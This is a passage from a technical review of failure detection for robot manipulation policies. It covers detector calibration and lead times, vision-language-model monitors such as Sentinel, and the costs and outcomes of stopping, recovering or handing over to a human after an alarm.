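The best window length varied by detector. Measured by timestep-wise accuracy, it was 15 predictions for STAC and logpZO and 45 for action-chunk entropy, while random network distillation on its own did best with a single score. FIPER's two scores used windows of 25 and 50, which are long for some of the tasks. A chair-pushing episode has at most 22 predictions, so both windows cover all of it and act as running sums. The per-step threshold limits the effect of episode length on these sums because it compares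 the sum after, for example, ten predictions with the sums after ten predictions in past successes. But few past successes are left for comparison once an episode has outlasted most of them.

### Alarms compared with labelled onsets

Labelled failure onsets make it possible to check whether an early alarm came before or after the failure began. Ma and colleagues trained their detector, FailureSpot, on labels for individual steps. They tested it on unseen tasks with 15 values of α between 2% and 90%, and plotted balanced accuracy over steps against the average alarm time in failed episodes. At the value of α with the highest balanced accuracy, the average alarm came before the average labelled onset.

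This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. In the five-episode example, the average alarm comes at 10 seconds and the average onset at 10.4, but two of the four alarms are late and one failure is missed, which becomes clear only when alarm and onset times are compared within each episode. A user would also need labelled episodes from the new tasks to pick the best α this way. Balanced accuracy over steps counts an alarm before the onset as an error, because the robot is still working normally then, so it discourages the early warnings that timestep-wise accuracy rewards.

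By contrast, when Huang and colleagues replayed surgical recordings as if they were live, FoMo-FD's alarms from the wrist camera came an average of 0.98 seconds after the onset of failure. This average covers only failures that the detector had also caught in the main test. The physical robot takes about ten observations a second, so it would move for about ten more steps during that delay. Huang and colleagues counted only alarms after the onset as detections, so their test measures how quickly FoMo-FD reacts to failures and could not have shown that it predicts them.

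### Lead times in LM-X

Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, report alarms that come before the onset. LM-X is a VLA with about 6 billion parameters that estimates the reliability of its own actions. Besides the flow-matching velocity v, its network outputs a variance σ² for each element of the velocity. If u is the correct velocity in training, the loss is

(v − u)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ².

A large variance reduces the penalty for an error but raises the second term. For a fixed error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so the network learns to output a high variance where its velocity is usually wrong. LM-X carries this variance along the flow path to the final actions and averages it into one uncertainty value, Uₜ. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that this value does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

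The detector responds to the increase in uncertainty, Uₜ − Uₜ₋₁, because uncertainty can stay high without anything going wrong. It raises an alarm when the increase exceeds a threshold at three consecutive steps. The researchers chose the threshold so that 10% of successful validation episodes triggered an alarm, and they measured the time from the alarm to the labelled onset of failure. The test covered seven real tasks with ten failures each.

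Two versions had the same architecture and the same training on each task. One started from scratch, and the other had already trained on more than 20,000 hours of robot data, including over 1,000 hours of failed attempts. Pretraining raised the mean lead time from 0.93 to 1.54 seconds. The lead time increased on all seven tasks, and with pretraining it ranged from 1.39 seconds for inserting a precision part to 1.85 seconds for moving a roll of tape.

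The consistent improvement suggests that pretraining helps, but the absolute lead times are harder to interpret. Lou and colleagues report them without a miss rate, so a long average could come from a few easily predicted failures. Chance alarms can also raise the average. If a chance alarm comes 5 seconds before one failure in ten, and genuine alarms come 1 second before the other nine, the mean lead time is 1.4 seconds. A median and a miss rate would make the result much easier to judge.

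One recorded insertion also shows that a failure doesn't always follow a warning. The warning came on while the robot aimed at the part and cleared after the grasp, then came on again as the insertion began and cleared once the tip was in its slot. Stopping at either warning would have interrupted an attempt that was going well.

### Enough time to respond

Whether 1.54 seconds of warning is enough depends on who or what has to respond. A robot that takes 15 actions a second can discard the rest of its action chunk within about 0.07 seconds of an alarm, and then needs only the time to brake. If researchers measured the lead time on recordings, the detector's computing time reduces it. SAFE's computing time is negligible, but STAC takes 1.45 seconds per step with 256 samples, which would use almost all of the 1.54 seconds.

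A person who is watching the robot with a hand on the stop button can probably also react in time. Someone who has to turn to a screen, work out what the robot is doing and take over the controls probably needs several seconds, so even the longest average warning in *LM-X*, 1.85 seconds, is likely to be too short for them to prevent the failure. An alarm that comes one second after the failure begins is too late for anyone to prevent it, but it may still be early enough to keep a robot that has dropped a needle from pressing its empty gripper into the tissue.

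## Adding a vision-language model that reasons about failure

When a fast score such as STAC's crosses its threshold, the operator learns that something is probably wrong, but not whether, for example, the ring has slipped or the arm is jittering above the peg. If the arm smoothly places the round ring instead of the square one, the score may not rise. Detecting that failure requires comparing the robot's actions with its instructions. Vision-language models can make this comparison because they accept both images and text, and they can describe the problem in words. However, they are slow, and their false-alarm rate is unknown.

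### How Sentinel uses video

Sentinel leaves erratic motion to STAC and uses a vision-language model to look for failures of progress, which are usually less urgent.

The model receives a video of the episode so far, at about one frame per second, along with a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It is prompted to write questions about how the robot and the objects have moved, answer them, assess whether the robot can still finish in time, and end with "ok" or "failure". Agia and colleagues found that the model described the video more accurately when it wrote its own questions. The task descriptions are detailed. For example, the policy that pushes a chair under a table tends to fail by rotating the chair, so the description specifies that the chair should not rotate to either side.

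The video is essential. On the box-closing task, GPT-4o flagged every successful episode as a failure when it received only the latest image, because it could not detect whether the lids were closed. With video, it flagged 9% of them.

The choice of model mattered just as much. With the same video prompt, GPT-4o raised no alarm on 91% of successful episodes in the box task, but on only 5% in the task of covering an object. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 35% on the box task and 84% on the cover task. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o for the box task and Claude for the cover task, where a majority vote over three prompts also reduced Claude's false alarms from 16% to 7%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a user would still need labelled episodes of the task to check.

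### Detection and false alarms of the combination

Sentinel raises an alarm when either part does. Each cell below gives the share of failures flagged, then the share of successes flagged. The last column gives these shares if an alarm required both parts. It is calculated from the other three columns by adding the two parts' separate shares and subtracting the share flagged by either, and it is approximate because of rounding.

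| Task and main kind of failure | STAC | Vision-language model | Either (Sentinel) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic motion | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% | 76% / 2% |
| Closing a box, lack of progress | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% | 57% / 0% |
| Covering an object, cover in the wrong place | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% | 9% / 3% |
| Pushing a real chair, chair turns away | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% | 70% / 0% |

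On the erratic box test, adding the vision-language model raises the detection rate by one percentage point and the false alarm rate by seven, so overall accuracy falls from 96% to 91%. On the two tests where the policy fails to make progress, it raises the detection rate by 31 and 76 points. A user who knew that a policy only failed erratically would do better without the vision-language model, but few users can know that in advance.

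The tests used recorded episodes, and the detection times do not appear to include GPT-4o's response time. On its own, GPT-4o flagged erratic box failures after about 21 seconds on average, in episodes of at most 24 seconds. Its mean response time was 14.0 seconds, so on a working robot the answer would have come at about 35 seconds, after the episode had ended with the lids still open.

### What happens to the false-alarm limit

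Let F be the event that the fast detector raises an alarm in a new successful episode, and V the event that the vision-language model does. If either can stop the robot, then

P(F or V) ≤ P(F) + P(V) ≤ α + v,

where v is the model's false-alarm rate. The results for lack of progress on the box task reach this limit. The two parts raised their false alarms in different episodes, so 3% and 11% add up to 14%.

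Calibrating STAC doesn't limit v, the vision-language model's false alarm rate. GPT-4o raised no false alarms in the ten successful chair episodes, but a model with a true rate of 25% would also raise none with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. These ten episodes therefore can't rule out a combined false alarm rate of 30% at α = 5%.

The model could instead have only a veto, so that the robot stops when the fast detector raises an alarm and the model agrees. As with FIPER's AND rule,

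P(F and V) ≤ P(F) ≤ α,

whatever the model answers. Even a model that answered at random would preserve the limit, but it would also veto correct alarms at random. The last column of the table shows how much detection a veto could lose. On the cover task, the share of failures flagged would fall from 88% to 9%, because STAC rarely gives the model anything to confirm.

A veto also delays every alarm until the model responds, which removes the benefit of a fast detector unless the robot pauses while it waits. Agia and colleagues chose the OR rule partly because it lets the detector and the model each run at their own speed, even if a slow network delays the model's response.

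### Calibrating the model's verdict

The conformal recipe works for a yes-or-no verdict if "failure" counts as 1 and "ok" as 0, but it can only keep the model or switch it off. With 19 successes and α = 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 19 verdicts. If the model flagged none of them, the threshold is 0 and its later "failure" verdicts raise alarms. If it flagged at least one, the threshold is 1 and it can never raise an alarm. A model with a 9% false-alarm rate would flag none of the 19, and so be kept, with probability 0.91¹⁹, or 17%. With 99 successes, a model could flag up to four and still be kept.

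A numeric score gives the user more choice. For example, the model could estimate how much of the task is complete, and the detector could raise an alarm when progress falls too far behind that of past successes. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReAP* with RoboMeter, a progress model pretrained on a large collection of robot episodes. They fine-tuned it on their own recordings and set a minimum progress level that varied with time. On LIBERO-10, balanced accuracy was 74% for OpenVLA and 83% for pi-0. Each estimate took 109 milliseconds, far less than a written analysis from a cloud model. Some failed episodes still received high progress scores.

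A numeric score also makes joint calibration possible. Let s be the fast score and v now the model's failure score, such as the shortfall in progress. A first set of successes supplies a typical value μ and a spread w for each score. For every success in a second set, the user keeps the largest standardised excess of either score,

D = maxₜ max[(sₜ − μₛ)/wₛ, (vₜ − μᵥ)/wᵥ],

and takes q as the conformal quantile of these values. The detector raises an alarm when either standardised score exceeds q. This happens in a new success exactly when its D exceeds q, so the rank proof limits false alarms for the pair to α, with no second term to add. At α = 5%, the second set needs 19 successes, whereas separate limits of 2.5% for each score would need 39.

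The guarantee requires the detector to query the model on the same schedule during calibration and in use. It no longer holds if the provider replaces the model, because the calibration scores came from the old one. Agia and colleagues leave joint calibration to future work.

### A fast detector that triggers slow reasoning

Sentinel queries its vision-language model twice per episode whether or not anything looks wrong. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use a fast detector to decide when slow reasoning is needed:

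1. The fast detector uses an embedding of the current observation to check whether it is unusual.
2. If it is, a large language model starts to reason about whether the anomaly matters and what the robot should do.
3. Meanwhile, the planner allows only motions that keep the fallback options reachable.
4. When the answer arrives, the robot carries on or takes the chosen fallback.

The third step makes the delay tolerable. Suppose a drone can reach a landing site from up to 100 metres away, flies at 5 metres per second and has to wait 14 seconds for an answer. It covers 70 metres in that time. If it is flying directly away from a site more than 30 metres behind it, the planner has to slow it down or turn it to keep the site within reach until the answer comes.

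Most of the learned policies discussed so far have no planner that could check this. The policy for the ring plans about one second ahead and has no list of fallbacks. A table-mounted arm can often keep its options available by holding still, though not if the ring is slowly slipping out of its gripper.

If the robot takes a fallback only when the language model confirms the alarm, the false-alarm limit still holds, as it does with a veto. The design also needs few queries, because most successful episodes never trigger one. However, the language model is never queried about failures that the fast detector misses. If all the images of the round ring look familiar, the fast detector raises no alarm, so the language model never checks whether it is the right ring. Sentinel's scheduled queries could catch this error.

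### Zero-shot and trained failure models

A general-purpose model can perform badly when the signs of failure are small. In their surgical study, Huang and colleagues tested a monitor modelled on Sentinel's. It used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, without training on the tasks. The prompt described the task and its possible failures, and the model returned an uncalibrated yes or no.

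| Camera | Failures flagged | Successes with an alarm | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20.3% | 12.5% | 53.9% |
| Wrist | 17.8% | 16.2% | 50.8% |

With the wrist camera, a failure was hardly more likely overall to trigger an alarm than a success, but results varied widely between tasks. All the wrist camera's false alarms came from the ring task, where the model flagged 13 of 20 successes. Across the two cameras, it flagged 19 of 20 disturbances of a shunt, with no false alarms on that task, but only 1 of 40 dropped needles. These results are for one small model and do not show how a larger one would perform, but they illustrate why users should not assume that a false-alarm rate measured on one task will hold on another.

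Other researchers have trained vision-language models specifically to recognise failures. An early example is AHA (2024). Liu and colleagues say it treats failure detection as free-form visual reasoning, so the model can explain a failure as well as flag it. Guardian (2025) learns to detect and reason about failures in detail from automatically synthesised examples, and covers errors in the robot's plan as well as in its execution. Synthetic failures reduce the need to record real ones, but they help only if they resemble the failures that occur in use. An explanation could help an operator choose a response, since a slipped ring and a wrong ring need different corrections. Calibration is still necessary, because the model can give a fluent explanation for a false alarm.

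### Predicting the result of a proposed action

ReAP, the detector of Liu and colleagues, gives no explanation and uses no language model. It addresses a different limit of fast scores, which is that the current image may look normal although the next action will cause a failure. ReAP has two parts:

- **The detector** estimates risk from the current camera images. It is a small network on top of a pretrained image encoder, and it compresses the images into an embedding before computing the risk.
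- **The predictor** takes this embedding and the actions the policy proposes, and predicts the embedding that will follow. The detector's last layer then converts the prediction into a risk.

Training needs only the outcome of each episode. The target is 0 throughout a successful episode and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. For LIBERO-10, the researchers used 300 training episodes per policy, 50 for choosing settings, 50 successes for calibration and 150 for testing. For RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, they used 192 training and 96 test episodes per policy. The table averages results over α from 5% to 25%.

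| Policy and test | Balanced accuracy, SAFE-MLP | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, ReAP | Timestep-wise accuracy, SAFE-MLP | Timestep-wise accuracy, FIPER | Timestep-wise accuracy, ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.687 | 0.808 | 0.770 | 0.622 | 0.559 | 0.701 |
| pi-0, LIBERO-10 | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.780 |
| pi-0.5, RoboTwin | 0.668 | 0.815 | 0.785 | 0.589 | 0.645 | 0.701 |
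| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.779 | 0.551 | 0.541 | 0.651 |

ReAP has the highest timestep-wise accuracy in every row, but its balanced accuracy is clearly the best only for Fast-WAM. ReAP's main advantage is therefore earlier alarms. The researchers also trained SAFE on their rising targets instead of its usual labels. With the usual labels, SAFE-MLP's balanced accuracy for OpenVLA was 0.797, higher than ReAP's, but its alarms came very late.

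On LIBERO-10, ReAP raised alarms before the failure began, on average by 8% of the episode's length for OpenVLA and 4.5% for pi-0. These averages exclude failures that ReAP missed. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated when each failure began.

ReAP calibrates a time-varying band for each part and raises an alarm when either crosses its own. Liu and colleagues derive the resulting limit of 2α, but they use plain quantiles and so claim no finite-sample guarantee even for one part. Their alarm counts for one training run at α = 15% show the effect of the OR rule:

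| Alarm rule | OpenVLA, failures flagged | OpenVLA, successes with an alarm | pi-0, failures flagged | pi-0, successes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 45 of 75 | 14 of 75 | 47 of 60 | 2 of 90 |
| Predictor | 58 of 75 | 13 of 75 | 42 of 60 | 2 of 90 |
| Either | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 |
| Both | 41 of 75 | 6 of 75 | 38 of 60 | 1 of 90 |

For OpenVLA, the OR rule interrupted 28% of successful runs, almost twice the nominal 15%. For pi-0, it caught four more failures than the better component alone and added only one false alarm.

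To check that the predictor uses the proposed actions, the researchers replaced them with actions from another episode of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy for OpenVLA fell from 0.764 to 0.665, so it does use them. But looking ahead brought only a modest gain in this test. The predictor looks just one step ahead for OpenVLA, and the detector, which ignores the actions, reached 0.744.

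ReAP is fast enough to check every action chunk before the robot executes it. On an A800 graphics card, the detector took about 10 milliseconds, and the predictor added 14 milliseconds to the 67 that pi-0.5 took. On three real tasks with 40 test episodes each, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. ReAP ran live on the robot, but its alarms did not stop the arm.

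## Stopping, recovering or calling a human

An alarm is useful only if responding to it leads to a better outcome than letting the robot continue. That depends on the robot's state, the time left and how disruptive a false alarm would be.

### What each response needs

| Response | Time | Physical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Braking time | The robot and its load are stable at rest |
| Retreat and retry | Seconds of motion, plus another attempt | The way back is clear and the objects are still within reach |
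| Resample or replan | At least one new prediction | The policy can produce a better action from the current state |
| Switch to a fallback controller | Very little, if the controller is already running | The robot is in a state that the controller can handle |
| Hand over to a person | Seconds to minutes | The robot can wait safely, and the person can see the scene |

Stopping is usually safe for a tabletop arm with an empty gripper, but it may not be when the arm is carrying something. An arm that freezes while holding a pan over a lit burner leaves the pan there, and a gripper that loses power in an emergency stop may drop what it holds. A mobile base also needs room to brake. If it is moving at 1 metre per second and slows gently, at 0.5 metres per second squared, it travels another metre before stopping, while harder braking can tip a tall robot. These robots need a planned stop, such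 as setting the load down first, and therefore an earlier alarm.

Replanning also takes time, during which the robot keeps moving. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of 286 milliseconds for a new prediction. At ten actions a second, the robot carries out three more actions of the old chunk before it can switch. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes another way to change the plan, by adding a recovery prompt to the instruction after several consecutive high scores and later restoring the original wording.

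In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how long a response can still succeed. They saved the simulator's state each time the policy produced a new chunk, then restarted from that state several times with different responses. They called a state recoverable if the estimated chance of finishing the task within the original time limit was at least 50%.

OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned OpenVLA that predicts chunks of actions, reached a state from which it could recover by continuing in only 14 of 66 failed episodes. In those 14, the last such state came at a median of step 44 out of 220. A scripted manoeuvre that froze the arm, released any held object and drew back before the policy resumed raised the number of episodes with a recoverable state from 14 to 33. But when the policy was weakened with strong noise in its actions, the same manoeuvre reduced the number from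 51 to 41 of 87. A recovery routine therefore needs testing with the policy it is meant to help.

### Costs over 1,000 episodes

Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of exactly α = 0.05 and catches 80% of failures. Each alarm takes 2 minutes of a person's time, and each missed failure takes 15 minutes to put right. Over 1,000 episodes, the costs depend heavily on how often the policy fails:

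| | Policy fails in 20% of episodes | Policy fails in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 160 | 8 |
| Failures missed | 40 | 2 |
| False alarms | 40 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 80% | 14% |
| Minutes spent on alarms | 400 | 115 |
| Minutes spent on missed failures | 600 | 30 |
| Total with the monitor | 1,000 | 145 |
| Total without it | 3,000 | 150 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but with the more reliable policy it saves only 5 minutes, and six out of seven alarms interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded. An operator who sees so many false alarms may start to dismiss alarms, which would eliminate the saving.

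The calculation also assumes that the response rescues every failure the detector catches. If a failed rescue takes 17 minutes (2 for the alarm and 15 for the failure), one rescue in six has to work for the monitor to break even at a 20% failure rate. At a 1% failure rate, about 96% have to work.

### Choosing alpha from costs

Let p be the policy's failure rate, d(α) the share of failures caught at a given α, F the cost of a false alarm and S the net saving from catching a failure. Compared with having no monitor, the average saving per episode is

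p · d(α) · S − (1 − p) · α · F.

Raising α helps as long as the additional failures caught are worth more than the additional false alarms, which means

d′(α) > (1 − p)·F / (p·S),

where d′(α) is the number of percentage points by which detection rises for each percentage point of α. In the example, F is 2 minutes and S is 15 − 2 = 13. If only a share r of rescues works, S falls to 15r − 2.

At a 20% failure rate, the right-hand side is 0.62, so raising α from 5% to 6% is worthwhile if it catches at least 0.62 percentage points more of the failures. At a 1% failure rate, the increase must catch at least 15 points more. A reliable policy therefore needs a much smaller α. Calibrating a smaller α takes more successful runs, but a reliable policy produces them quickly.

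The rule requires the curve d(α), which can only be estimated from recorded failures. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, give two points on this curve for pi-0.5. They trained a small classifier on the policy's internal vectors and tested it on 2,772 held-out LIBERO episodes, of which 4.9% failed. At a threshold of 0.99, it flagged 80% of failures and 2.0% of successes. At 0.90, it flagged 96% of failures and 6.1% of successes.

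Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate by about 3.9 percentage points for each percentage point it adds to the false alarm rate. At this failure rate, lowering the threshold saves time in this example if that ratio is above 3.0. The lower threshold therefore takes slightly less time, about 239 minutes per 1,000 episodes compared with 262, but only if the extra failures it catches are as easy to rescue as the others.

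### Experiments that act on the alarm

Most studies of failure detection only evaluate it offline. Researchers replay recorded episodes and note when an alarm would have come. A few experiments from 2026, mostly in simulation, use the alarm to change what the robot does during the episode.

Landeg and Tambe's controller, Backtrack, pauses the policy at an alarm, reverses the arm's recent motion and lets the unchanged policy try again. It reverses the motion the arm actually achieved. If an object had blocked the arm, reversing the commands would undo a movement that never took place. Displaced objects stay where they are. On LIBERO's long tasks, with 2,500 episodes per policy and the same time limit with and without Backtrack, the results were:

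| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| pi-0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| pi-0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

The researchers chose the settings partly on the same random seeds. On the two seeds they had held back, the gain was about the same for SmolVLA and pi-0-FAST but only 0.7 points for pi-0.5.

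They express the trade-off as cF − bS, where F and S are the shares of failures and successes without the controller, c is the fraction of failures it recovers, and b is the fraction of successes it turns into failures. On LIBERO's Object suite, pi-0.5 succeeds 124 times for every failure, so losing 1% of successes would outweigh recovering every failure. Backtrack had almost no effect on that suite.

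False alarms can be nearly harmless when the response is mild. Backtrack intervened at least once in 33.7% of pi-0-FAST's long episodes, but the policy alone fails in only 14.7%, so at most 44% of those first alarms can have been correct. Success still rose by seven points.

A more sensitive threshold can also reduce task success. For pi-0.5, a threshold of 0.90 with retreats of up to 150 steps lowered success on the long tasks by 1.9 points compared with no controller, even though 0.90 looked better than 0.99 in the calculation above. The retreats may have used up too much of the time limit. Detection rates on recordings don't measure how retreats affect success, so a developer has to choose the threshold with the response switched on.

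CheckVLA computes a failure score by comparing predicted with actual camera observations, and uses a conformal band with α = 5% to raise alarms. After an alarm, the policy rewrites the rest of its action chunk. In 606 simulated household episodes without artificial disturbances, this raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%. Replanning at regular intervals without alarms reached 64.8%, so nearly half of the gain did not require a detector. CheckVLA turned 21.6% of the failures into successes and 2.7% of the successes into failures.

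Liu and colleagues also report a larger gain on the RoboCasa365 benchmark, from 23.1% without these interventions to 34.1% with them. An 11-point gain is hard to reconcile with their count of rewrites, which occurred in only 4.8% of undisturbed benchmark episodes. The count may cover only episodes that would have succeeded anyway.

There is less evidence from real robots. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 40 attempts at packing reels, with 18 failures. The monitor detected 15 of the failures, predefined recovery routines fixed 13 of those, and the robot completed 35 attempts. If each failure happened in a separate attempt and would have ended it, the robot would have completed 22 without the monitor. There were no false recoveries, but 22 failure-free attempts are too few to exclude a false-alarm rate of 12%. The results of these experiments cover success and recovery but not physical damage.

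### When a reset costs more than it saves

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues reached a more sceptical result for the simplest response, which is to stop, reset the scene and start again. They measured cost in resets and set the price of time so that a typical successful episode costs 0.1 resets. The monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

f* = [p/(1 − p)] · d · c · (T − t) / (Δ + C).

Here d is the share of failures caught, c is the cost of one step, T is the length of a failed episode, and t is the average step at which the alarm comes. Δ is the cost of an unneeded reset minus the time saved by ending early an attempt that would have succeeded, and C is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start.

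A failed attempt ends in a reset with or without an alarm, so stopping early saves only the remaining time. One tested monitor counts how long the gripper has hardly moved. For OpenVLA-OFT, which failed in 13.7% of episodes, this monitor detected 88% of failures and saved 87 of 220 steps on each, equivalent to 0.09 resets. Each false alarm added the equivalent of 1.24 resets, canceling the savings from about 14 detected failures. The monitor would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.25%, although its threshold was set to give 5%.

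Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could raise false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3% of successes before it cost more than never intervening, depending on the policy and the timing of the false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared several monitors with never intervening, and none demonstrably lowered the cost for the two policies at normal strength. A classifier modelled on SAFE lowered it slightly in three of six tests with weakened policies, which failed more often.

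The result depends on every failure in these experiments being a harmless timeout. If each unstopped failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate for OpenVLA-OFT would rise from 1.0% to about 11% by the same formula, and the monitor would give a net benefit. Stopping and resetting is therefore a poor response when failures only waste time, but becomes much better when they cause damage.

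### One operator for several robots

A person can watch the robot and decide when to step in, or the robot can ask for help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that someone watching the robot must pay constant attention and predict accurately what it will do next. This kind of supervision also requires one person per robot.

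When robots ask for help, the number of alarms limits how many robots one person can look after. Suppose that episodes in the 1,000-episode example last one minute and that a robot waits while the operator helps it. At a 20% failure rate, 1,000 episodes take 1,400 minutes, and the operator is busy for 400 of them. One operator can look after at most 3.5 robots, even without counting missed failures. At a 1% failure rate, the limit is 9.7 robots, but without false alarms it would be 63. Because alarms sometimes coincide, robots would have to wait for help even with far fewer robots per operator than these limits.

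Some systems try to reduce the human work per robot. In *HELP* (2026), a model predicts when a takeover is necessary, and one operator handles takeovers and resets for several robots. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot that asks about ambiguous instructions and requests physical help only when none of its candidate actions would do the task. On a task with a cup, its intervention rate was 0.06, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for two earlier methods, with each question counted as one step of intervention.

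### Outcomes that a stop hides

If every alarm in the 20% example leads to a stop, nobody learns how 200 of the episodes would have ended. The other 800 run to the end, and 40 of them fail. The logged failure rate is therefore 5%, although the policy's actual rate is 20%, and false alarms can't be counted from the log.

Each recalibration on such a log raises the detector's false-alarm rate. The successes that finished are those whose scores stayed below the threshold, so the next threshold is lower. Starting from a false-alarm rate of 5%, one recalibration at α = 5% raises it to about 9.75%, and a second to about 14.3%, even though the robot behaves as before.

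A developer can avoid this by first running the detector in shadow mode, where it computes scores but triggers no response. Later, the developer can let a random share of alarmed episodes continue under supervision, provided that a failure would do no harm. For example, if 20 of 200 alarmed episodes continue and 16 of them fail, the developer can estimate that 80% of alarms are real, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%.

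In simulation, the developer can try both options from the same saved state, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did. To validate the comparison, they checked that restored episodes reproduced the original motion, which they did in all 3,000 checks.

### Resumed episodes and repeated alarms

After a retreat, the episode no longer resembles the ones in the calibration set. It runs late, so a time-varying band compares it with the wrong stage of the task. A running sum such as SAFE-MLP's stays high and may trigger the alarm again immediately unless the detector resets the sum.

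Liu and colleagues state that CheckVLA's guarantee covers only the first unnecessary intervention. Of the 606 household episodes, 34.8% had at least one rewrite and 7.9% had two or more. The usual false-alarm rate counts an episode only once, even if an operator has to answer five alarms during it. A deployed system should therefore report alarms per episode as well as the share of episodes with an alarm.

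To limit repeated alarms, Landeg and Tambe's Backtrack ignores the failure score for 50 steps after each retreat and allows at most three retreats per episode in the main tests. These rules prevent endless loops, but ignoring the score leaves the robot unmonitored for those 50 steps.

A guarantee for the whole episode is possible in principle. If the system allows three alarms, the user could calibrate the detector separately for the original attempt, the attempt after the first retreat and the attempt after the second, using α/3 each time. With a total α of 5%, each stage would need at least 59 successful examples, and those for the later two stages would have to come from attempts that succeeded after one and two retreats respectively. No published detector for learned robot policies appears to do this.

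### Retraining on flagged episodes

Alarms also show developers where the policy needs more data. When a person takes over and completes the task, the recording contains correct actions from situations that ordinary demonstrations leave out. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) found on three tasks that training on such recordings improved a diffusion policy significantly more than training on the same number of ordinary demonstrations.

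The robot's own actions before a takeover are poor examples to imitate. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, therefore limits training to chunks in which the human supplied every action. A chunk is typically 30 actions, or one second, and the first few possible starting points after each takeover are left out. The operator decides when to step in in that system, but the same rule would work when an alarm prompts the takeover.

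Retraining changes how to value an operator's time. *ARMADA* (2025), which combines failure detection with shared human control of several robots, treats a busier operator as a sign of efficient data collection, whereas the cost example counts every minute of the operator's time as a loss. Under both views, a false alarm wastes that time if the operator only repeats what the policy would have done correctly.

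Flagged episodes are a biased sample of failures because they include only the kinds that the detector catches. If the detector never flags the smooth placement of a wrong ring, no correction for it enters the training data, and the retrained policy will probably keep making that mistake. Checking a random sample of unflagged episodes would reveal such failures. The ensemble method of Römer, Seeliger and colleagues chooses new demonstrations without waiting for alarms, but it can miss scenes that look simple but are difficult. However the new data are chosen, the retrained policy needs a newly calibrated threshold.
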